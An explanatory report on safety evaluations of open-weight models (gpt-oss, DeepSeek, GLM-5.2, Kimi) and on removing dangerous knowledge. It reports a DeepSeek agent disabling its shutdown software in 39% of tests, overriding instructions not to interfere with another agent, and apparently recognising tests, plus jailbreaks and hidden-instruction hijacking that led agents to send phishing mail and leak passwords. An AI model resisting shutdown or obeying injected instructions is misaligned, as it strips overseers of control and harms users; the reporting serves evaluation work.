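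That standard is much harder to meet, and it could make almost any strong open model look unacceptable. OpenAI could reply that a well-funded start-up might start with DeepSeek or Qwen instead, so withholding gpt-oss would not stop it. OpenAI could also reply that the start-up makes its own decision to publish and could run its own safety tests first. These replies limit OpenAI's responsibility for the outcome, but they don't show that the retrained model would be below the High threshold.

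Zhang proposes that developers describe the assumed attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. The description would cover technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and the time available. OpenAI's description covers technical skill, data and money fairly well but does not specify how long the attacker can keep working. METR's recommendations had to fit into 14 business days, whereas someone who has downloaded the weights can continue for years.

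### Tools that arrive later

The highest performance attainable from a published model can rise even though the published weights stay the same. OpenAI used stronger models to create training material for gpt-oss. Later attackers can do the same with newer models, and they can also use better training methods and better software for running agents. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning have together improved models significantly beyond their advertised performance.

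By the time someone finds a way to make gpt-oss much more dangerous, a newer open-weight model may be more capable even without modification. The method would then add little to the marginal risk of gpt-oss. It would matter more to attackers with only one graphics card if the newer models were too large to run on it.

Repeating the test could reveal such changes. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test a model again whenever its training data, architecture, tools or agent abilities change materially. Developers can no longer withdraw weights that are already public, but they could still use a worse result to warn defenders and to help decide about the next release.

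The method also becomes harder to use as models improve. A developer whose tuned model clearly exceeds o3 needs a stronger reference model that is still known to be below the threshold, and such models are becoming scarce. Zhang cites Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. After extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that the model could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Malicious fine-tuning can make a test more realistic, but it cannot rule out a dangerous capability when the model is not clearly below the threshold.

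### Reactions to the study

Several commentators praised OpenAI for doing the test at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), considers fine-tuning a mandatory part of safety testing for open models. He also approved of OpenAI's combination of an absolute limit with a comparison to existing models, provided that different results would have stopped the release. OpenAI did not say what results would have stopped it, which is a problem for its supporters as well as its critics.

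Mowshowitz was less convinced that gpt-oss added so little. One biology comparison seemed to him to show a potentially substantial jump, and gpt-oss was faster and cheaper to run than Kimi K2. He also worried that small increases would add up over repeated releases. But he conceded that if the other companies were going to release their models regardless, OpenAI's small addition would not matter much.

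Mowshowitz's main objection was that the models display their unfiltered reasoning, which other developers can use as training material. He expected Chinese companies in particular to learn from it and catch up faster, and he called the release a huge mistake for that reason. The test was never meant to measure this risk. A finding that gpt-oss is below High in biology and cybersecurity does not rule it out, because the harm he feared would come through other companies' later models.

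Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the company credit for the fine-tuning, seeking useful outside advice and disclosing which recommendations it had followed, but he did not always agree with its reasoning. He also recalled that OpenAI had once committed to equally rigorous tests for all its frontier models, had not kept the commitment and had then quietly removed it. David Manheim, who is sceptical about publishing the weights of leading models, thought OpenAI had acted about as responsibly as possible, though he called that "a very low bar". He considered gpt-oss unlikely to be much more useful to a bioterrorist than what other providers already offered without monitoring.

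According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology evaluations but saw about a 25% chance that people would later conclude that gpt-oss had High capability. He still thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance.

Someone could find every part of OpenAI's argument convincing and still believe there was a risk of that size. If the four conditions at the start of this section were independent and each had a 93% chance of being true, there would be about a 75% chance that all four were true. If one were false, the test would not have ruled out that gpt-oss was High, but gpt-oss might still not be High. Greenblatt's view also shows that a person can doubt the test's conclusion and still favor the release if they expect large enough benefits.

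### Who else can run such a test

Few other organizations have OpenAI's combination of training system, specialist biology data and stronger models. Any developer can still do the simplest part of the test, removing refusals, because it takes few resources. Finding out how much a model's dangerous abilities can increase with further training is much harder.

A company that can train a leading open-weight model already has much of the necessary computing power and engineering skill. It is more likely to lack biological data, access to experts and suitable tests. Outside specialists could fill some of these gaps, as SecureBio did for OpenAI. Models far behind the frontier could also require less work.

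A weak test can be worse than an openly missing one because it can make a model look safe when it isn't. If a developer uses poor data or trains for too short a time, the model's scores will barely rise, even if better fine-tuning would raise them a lot. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may miss dangerous capabilities and have an incentive to game the evaluations with superficial safeguards. They mention two recent toolkits that apply a range of modifications to a model, but find that neither covers all the relevant attacks or solves the problem of results changing with the training settings.

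A reader therefore needs to know how hard the developer tried. At a minimum, a report should state the assumed attacker, the data and computing power used, the methods that failed, and the result that would have prevented the release. OpenAI disclosed much of this, but not the last item. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case fine-tuning necessary before an open release. Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, helped write their framework, so the demand does not come only from companies that keep their weights closed.

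Most developers have published far less. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four approaches to evaluating such models and found that only one family met all four, while most met none.

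## DeepSeek and Qwen: releases with little published safety argument

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the world's most widely used open-weight models. The American developers OpenAI and Meta have used these models as baselines for gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer, respectively, comparing scores on biology tests. DeepSeek's published safety work on R1 instead measures how often the model gives answers it should refuse.

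According to press reports, an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis found that 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, or about 31, had published safety test results. The reports include no list of the models or definition of a safety test result, and the percentage could change a good deal depending on how models and results were counted. If a company released one model in ten sizes with a single safety report, that might count as one tested model out of ten, or ten out of ten. A model might also be included in the 3.6% even if its developer had tested only whether it insults people.

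### DeepSeek's tests of R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025. It describes the model's safety in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published later that year, and acknowledges two dangers. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, can make R1 produce plans for manufacturing explosives, and R1's stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. Anyone can also fine-tune a public model and weaken its built-in protections.

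The safety report in the paper's appendix doesn't follow up either point by testing what an attacker could achieve. It measures how often R1 gives unacceptable answers to:

- six public sets of test questions, on subjects such as self-harm, scams, social bias and copyright;
- 1,120 questions of DeepSeek's own, half in Chinese and half in English, covering 28 topics from terrorism and drug dealing to marital fidelity;
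- 9,330 questions in 50 languages;
- DeepSeek's own questions combined at random with 2,232 jailbreak prompts.

DeepSeek reports most results twice, once for R1 alone and once for R1 with the "risk control system" of its official service. That system checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the system sends the conversation to V3, another DeepSeek model, which checks R1's answer against 11 rules. The service can then retract the answer. Someone who downloads R1 gets the weights without this system.

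| Measure | R1 alone | R1 with risk control | V3 alone | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the six public sets (higher is safer) | 85.9% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Unsafe answers to those questions with jailbreaks | 85.9% | 4.3% | 36.4% | 30.4% |

DeepSeek concludes that R1 alone has a moderate level of safety, comparable to GPT-4o's, and that risk control raises it to a superior level. The comparison is fair for plain questions, and even somewhat favors GPT-4o, whose scores include the effect of any outside filters OpenAI used. But it doesn't hold under jailbreaks, where R1 alone gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. Risk control lowered R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks to 4.3%, but the service then refused 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts outright.

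Guo and colleagues say open models are vulnerable to jailbreaks because the copies people run themselves lack risk control. This can't be the whole explanation, because V3 also had no risk control in the test that produced 36.4%. R1 and V3 share a base model, so something in R1's later training probably made it easier to jailbreak than V3.

The comparison published in DeepSeek's report cannot have been the basis for releasing R1's weights, because DeepSeek took several of the benchmark results from a public leaderboard in April 2025, about three months after the release. It may have run other tests before the release, and it did train R1 on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

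### Willingness and ability

None of DeepSeek's safety tests shows whether R1 could help someone produce a pathogen or break into a network. They measure whether the model is willing to answer, and willingness is what an attacker with the weights can change most cheaply. An invented example shows how far the two can diverge:

| | Harmful requests answered | Answers that are correct | Useful answers per 100 requests | Useful answers once refusals are gone |
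|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 80% | 4 | 80 |
| Model B | 90% | 10% | 9 | 10 |

Model B does worse on a refusal test and gives slightly more real help as released, but once someone removes the refusals, Model A is eight times as useful to an attacker. R1's 85.9% result is therefore a problem for a company that wants to offer the model to customers, but on its own it is weak evidence of how much the release helped anyone plan an attack.

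Early outside testing in China had a similar focus. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) examined R1 and V3 using the risk categories of a government standard, "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". As its name suggests, the standard covers services, and a downloadable model becomes a service only when someone runs it for others. This may be one reason Chinese developers put so much effort into what a chatbot says to the public, although DeepSeek doesn't say so.

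DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and made strong claims about its ordinary capability. In an appendix, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor V3.2 on answering questions by web search, and with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing in Chinese. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was roughly level with leading American models. The most detailed public evidence on V4's ability to attack computer systems comes from the American and British governments.

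OpenAI and Meta published biology scores for Alibaba's Qwen models to support releasing their own models, and these scores are some of the most relevant figures on Qwen. Neither company reported fine-tuning Qwen to find its worst case, so the scores are a lower bound on what an attacker could get from it. DeepSeek also tested Qwen2.5 for its paper, and the model gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of the plain questions and 29.7% of the jailbroken ones.

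### The argument DeepSeek left unstated

DeepSeek did not set out a safety argument for publishing R1 in the way OpenAI did for gpt-oss. One can be assembled from its paper, with some gaps filled by inference:

1. Publishing strong models spreads useful technology and helps other researchers. (DeepSeek states this.)
2. R1's own training gives it a moderate level of safety. (DeepSeek states this.)
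3. Companies that offer R1 to users should add a risk control system. (DeepSeek recommends this.)
4. Responsibility for misuse therefore lies mainly with whoever deploys the model. (Inferred.)
5. More capable closed models exist, so an open model behind them adds little danger. (Inferred.)
6. Therefore the release is acceptable. (Inferred.)

The first claim is well supported. DeepSeek also released smaller models trained on R1's outputs. OpenAI, Meta and two governments have since examined Chinese models on their own machines, which they could not have done with closed models.

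The claim that deployers are responsible for safety works for a bank or a software company that builds a product on R1, because such a company knows its customers, can run filters and has a reputation to lose. But an attacker can deploy the model himself, and he has no reason to filter his own requests. Protection depends heavily on such safeguards. In DeepSeek's own tests with jailbreaks, 4.3% of answers were unsafe with risk control and 85.9% without it.

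The claim about the closed frontier is hard to reconcile with the way developers present their models. DeepSeek advertised R1 as matching OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, and its results for V4 implied that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. A developer that tells customers it has caught up can't easily tell safety critics that it is far behind. If outsiders find that a model lags further than its developer claims, their finding strengthens this part of the safety argument for releasing it.

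Companies also have reasons for open release that are unrelated to safety. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes strategies for turning adoption of open models into revenue, as well as substantial support from the Chinese government. *Two Loops* (2026), from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, leaves open whether the Chinese approach is a real preference or an adaptation to limits on advanced chips. Such motives don't make a safety argument wrong, but they explain why a company might publish weights without writing one.

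### CAISI's first evaluation

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' own services, so DeepSeek's risk control did not affect the results.

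The results fall into three groups that bear on an open release in different ways:

- **Capability.** The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.
- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests. The American reference models complied with 8%.
- **Hijacking.** An agent is a model that acts through tools such as email. Attackers can hide instructions in the material it reads, and agents built on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often as those built on leading American models. In simulations, they sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

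Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the study as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The government had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI is the main point of contact between the government and American AI companies. Readers therefore have good reason to check whether CAISI's findings depend on its interests.

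The jailbreak finding is well supported, since DeepSeek had itself measured 85.9% for R1 with its own questions and prompts. The two tests used different models and methods, so the figures are close partly by chance, but the company and a rival government agree that a downloaded copy was easy to jailbreak.

The capability finding supports releasing the weights, contrary to how Lutnick used it. If DeepSeek trailed far behind in cybersecurity, publishing its weights gave attackers less than they could have obtained by getting around a closed model's safeguards. The hijacking result matters greatly to a company that builds agents on DeepSeek, but hijacking harms the model's user and adds nothing to what a malicious user can do.

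Other tests have been more favorable to Chinese models. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports on tests by Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells AI governance tools, in which one Chinese model matched or beat Claude and GPT on safety. The results of refusal tests depend heavily on which questions and jailbreaks the tester picks, and a vendor has commercial reasons to publish them.

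### V4: two months behind, or eight

An open model's lag is the time between its release and the earlier release of a closed model that performs equally well. CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months for V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, while DeepSeek's own results imply two months.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined them with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

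*p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))*

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescaled ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The gap was wider on tests that developers could not have seen. V4 Pro was within 5 percentage points of Opus 4.6 on a public set of programming problems, but 16 points behind on a private set that CAISI had built. This may be because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to public tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, which counters the suspicion that it picked those on which a Chinese model did badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own science results to check that it was running the model properly.

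The cyber figure is weaker evidence because it is estimated from a sample of the challenges. On a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, V4 Pro's estimated score is 32%, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. Using a single ability score also assumes that models differ mainly in overall strength. A model that is unusually good at one dangerous task and mediocre elsewhere would get an unremarkable total.

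CAISI placed V4 Pro level with GPT-5, and OpenAI had treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry. CAISI's science questions don't cover making biological weapons, so the comparison does not show that V4 Pro would also be High. But a developer following OpenAI's rules could not have assumed that a model this capable was harmless and published its weights. The developer would first have needed to evaluate the model's biological capabilities with refusals removed, and probably after malicious fine-tuning as well.

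### Four to seven months in cybersecurity

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a shorter lag for cybersecurity alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

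AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and attacks on websites. They ranged from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to tasks for experts with ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty; both were released four months before it. V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

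The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. V4 Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on this test, so AISI's headline range understates its lag and fits GLM-5.2 better.

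AISI treats the simulated network as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The network also had no defenders watching for intruders. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so a determined attacker could probably do somewhat better.

V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but this hardly slowed the tests because AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

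One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help only if failures are partly due to chance, since a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. But a lag measured over equal numbers of attempts understates what a cheap model offers someone with a fixed budget.

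A few weeks earlier, Andrew Strait of AISI had suggested a gap of five to seven months, according to Figueiredo (2026), *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. The estimates are close, but they don't establish a steady trend. AISI's published figure depends on two open models, and the institute warns that the figure does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models.

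AISI values the lag because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to look for weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A developer could also use the lag to defend its release, arguing that a model four months behind gives attackers nothing that the frontier did not already have. But closed frontier models still have filters and account bans to limit misuse. Open models can also become more dangerous even if the lag stays constant. If closed models become dangerous in January, open models that follow four months later will be dangerous in May.

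### GLM-5.2 and the safeguards that remain

GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, and outsiders have examined its safeguards more closely than V4's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI that the model's cyber capabilities resemble those of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known weaknesses in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

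GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the request was worded. It refused most of 30 questions whose malicious purpose was obvious, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work without a stated malicious purpose. An attacker who described the work in neutral terms would not need to remove the model's refusals.

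GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the answers complied and how detailed they were, but did not check whether they were correct. The test again measured willingness, so the model's biological capability remains unknown.

CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own on cyber capability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, which calls for worst-case fine-tuning before an open release. CAISI's account suggests a wide gap between that framework and Z.ai's practice, though a company can endorse a standard before it has the staff or data to meet it.

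SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, also evaluated GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the evaluation found the model only a few months behind the best closed models in capability but far behind them in safety. Part of the safety gap would exist for any open model, however careful its developer, because nobody can enforce a guardrail on a downloaded copy.

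The same issue affects CAISI's comparison, which tested the American models with their hosts' filters and the Chinese models without any. Z.ai could object that this compares a complete service with a model alone. CAISI's reply is that it tested each model as people would get it. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to publish weights, but not for judging whose refusal training is better.

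CAISI's later work is also harder to dismiss as a campaign against Chinese AI, because some of its findings favor Chinese models. CAISI found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Fangcun's tests of an agent that resists shutdown

Chinese organizations also test domestic models, though often without naming them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests in which a Chinese research academy found high risks. In a July 2025 round, the academy tested 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. Most of its reported results are anonymous, so they are more useful to regulators and participating companies than to someone choosing a model to download.

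Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. The tests checked whether the model, when acting as an agent, would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or manipulate people. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including blackmail scenarios and access to dangerous tools.

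It still disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests in which it was warned of the shutdown. That fell to 2% when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere. The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that careful instructions solve most of the problem, but with open weights each user writes the instructions.

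These tests cover what a model does against its user's wishes and do not cover biology or hacking on a user's behalf. Fangcun tested the hosted model through DeepSeek's public service, so results might differ for a downloaded copy. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access and did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

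Fangcun defended DeepSeek more actively than DeepSeek did. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the results reflect problems common to large models, not specific to DeepSeek. He also pointed out that outsiders can examine open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones. Both points are reasonable, though Li predicts growing demand for independent assessments and has a business interest in it. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, added that training alone cannot make AI safe and that models need outside monitoring while they run. Developers that publish weights can recommend such monitoring to the people who run their models, but can't provide it themselves.

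### A baseline that nobody had shown to be safe

DeepSeek's safety report covers only refusals and unacceptable content, and it concerns the earlier R1, so OpenAI could not have used it to determine whether R1-0528 was a safe baseline for gpt-oss. OpenAI tested the rival models itself, but it did not adversarially fine-tune them as it did gpt-oss.

The missing tests therefore matter beyond the companies that skipped them. If GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 in hacking, another company can release an equally capable model and truthfully claim that the marginal risk is small, even if neither it nor Z.ai has established that a model with this level of hacking ability is safe to release.

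The developer of the most capable open model has the least excuse for publishing little safety argument, because it can't argue that an equally capable open model is already available. Z.ai was in this position with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It could compare the model only with closed models, whose safeguards do stop some attackers.

Pressure to limit such releases has also come from inside China. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post in July that Beijing was weighing the security risks of open weights against an innovation strategy built on them. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told her that China might decide, as the US had with the most capable closed models, that some models were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". Alibaba has since published models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and in December 2026 DeepSeek set conditions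 under which it would withhold a model's weights.

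## Taking dangerous knowledge out of the model

If a model never learned a dangerous procedure, every downloaded copy lacks that knowledge too. An attacker can try to add it through further training, or paste the missing material into a request. An argument for releasing the model because it lacks this knowledge therefore depends on how thoroughly the developer removed the knowledge and how much effort it takes to restore.

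Developers have three methods:

- Data filtering takes dangerous documents out of the training data, so the model never sees them.
- Unlearning is further training that suppresses knowledge the model already has.
- Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on the model and adjusts the weights so that such attacks achieve less.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, call training-data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". They say researchers still have to develop reliable unlearning. Stephen Casper was a lead writer of the report and helped lead the main experiment on filtering, so the two are not independent endorsements of filtering.

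### Suppressed knowledge comes back

Unlearning and tamper-resistant training are attractive because a developer can apply them to a finished model. Both have done badly under stronger tests.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that text on a forbidden subject no longer produces its usual internal activity, while harmless text still does. Che and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that circuit breaking resisted tampering better than the other methods they compared. But *Deep Ignorance* found that fine-tuning a protected model on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled the protection. An attacker could therefore remove the safeguard without dangerous material, and a company adapting the model for an innocent purpose could remove it by accident.

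Older results were no better. Qi and colleagues in 2024, and later Che and colleagues, examined TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both groups found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Attackers could undo existing methods in at most several hundred fine-tuning steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples.

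In 2023, Jain and colleagues offered the explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of abilities that remain underneath. A model can then fail every question on a subject and still need only a little training to answer them. A developer cannot tell from questions alone whether the knowledge is hidden or absent, and has to try to train it back for long enough to find out. A safeguard that lasts 100 training steps gives little protection because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run more.

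### A model trained without the documents

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford, tested filtering by training several models from scratch, with and without it. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. A program searched every training document for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total.
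2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, examined the other 8% and separated hazardous text from ordinary biology.

The stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained two or more terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. A milder version used the classifier only in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

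To measure what the models knew, the researchers used the biology part of WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge on which Meta later compared Muse Glimmer with its rivals. Someone can get 46% of the questions right without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

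On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the model with circuit breaking, so circuit breaking was more effective on that test. Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the kind of scientific documents the filter was built to catch, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models stayed substantially resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which had undone circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' scores.

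The computing for such an attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which comes to less than $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that running a few thousand more would cost an attacker very little. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle. WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and those are fairly harmless stand-ins. An attacker would need experts to assemble truly dangerous material.

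The attack may have had limited success because it put back far less text than had been removed. If the documents removed from the main phase were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens. The attack put back 0.3 billion, less than 1% of that. This comparison exaggerates the gap because much of the removed text was harmless, but an attacker with a much larger collection could probably do better.

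To make the filtered models more ignorant, the researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors in them and mixed the results into the final training phase. This did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

These results all come from small, text-only models that O'Brien and colleagues did not train to compete with others of their size. The attacks were the best one group could devise, and a better attack might recover the knowledge sooner.

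### When the facts are in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking interfered with this ability, and a model with both protections resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with only one. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

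O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person with a search tool could find the same passage without the model. That is a fair reply for single facts, but it does not cover a model that combines scattered papers into a procedure its user could not have worked out. The experiment did not test this, since the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A large model with strong general reasoning and a web browser might recover much more from what it reads than a 6.9-billion-parameter model could.

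### OpenAI's result with half the data

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss may seem to count against filtering. OpenAI filtered hazardous text out of the training data for gpt-oss and halved several other sources of biology data, which it had not halved for o4-mini. Yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests when neither refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues had expected o4-mini, which matches gpt-oss on general science and mathematics, to do better.

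They conclude that filtering brought no "easy wins". They also infer that attackers may gain little from extra biology data. But if adding the data back would not make the model more dangerous, removing it did little to make the model safer, so OpenAI cannot count the filtering as a safeguard in its safety argument.

The two studies are compatible, mainly because halving a subject is very different from removing it. If a fact appears in *n* training documents and a filter removes a share *r* of them, the model will still see it about

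*n × (1 − r)*

times. A fact in 20 documents survives in 10 of them after a cut of one half. If a filter catches 99%, the expected number is 0.2, so most such facts disappear altogether. A large model may learn almost as much from 10 copies as from 20, but it cannot memorize a fact it never sees.

OpenAI's comparison also covers only the halving. Wallace and colleagues do not report whether OpenAI also filtered o4-mini's training data for hazardous text. If it did, both models were trained without the worst material, and the comparison cannot show what removing it achieved.

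The tests also differed, in that WMDP mostly measures recall of specific facts, while OpenAI's tests include finding the error in a laboratory protocol. That task depends more on general reasoning and on ordinary biology that no developer would want to remove. Filtering may therefore work well for limiting recall of rare facts but poorly for limiting the troubleshooting skill that biosecurity specialists worry about more.

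The field lacks an experiment like *Deep Ignorance* on a leading model. O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, has looked into removing dangerous abilities that depend on specialized knowledge. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution".

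### Why hacking is harder to remove

Dangerous knowledge about software can't be separated from ordinary programming knowledge, whereas in biology a developer can hope that the dangerous material sits in a small, recognizable part of the scientific literature. To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to find where the program mishandles its input and understand what an attacker could do with it, and an attacker has to do the same. A model trained without any hacking manuals would still be able to read code and notice mistakes.

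Experiments on offensive language point to a similar limit. Some models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text resisted attacks less well than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. They did not test hacking, which seems to combine specialized knowledge of particular attack techniques with a general ability to follow what a program does. A model learns that ability from all the code in its training data.

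Hacking skill may also be easier to restore than biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues rely on good biological data being hard to find, since it takes experts to write and laboratories to check. Hacking exercises can be checked automatically, because an attempt either recovers the hidden text or fails. An attacker can therefore train the model on public exercises by reinforcing whatever works, without writing any instructions. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and gained little, but it reported no effort to remove hacking skill from that model beforehand, so there was no removed skill to restore.

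### Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba

In the autumn of 2026, three Chinese developers limited what their new models could do in an attack. The Chinese government had just proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, so the developers had legal as well as safety reasons for the limits.

Moonshot gave the most detail. On 24 October it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping the model's general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

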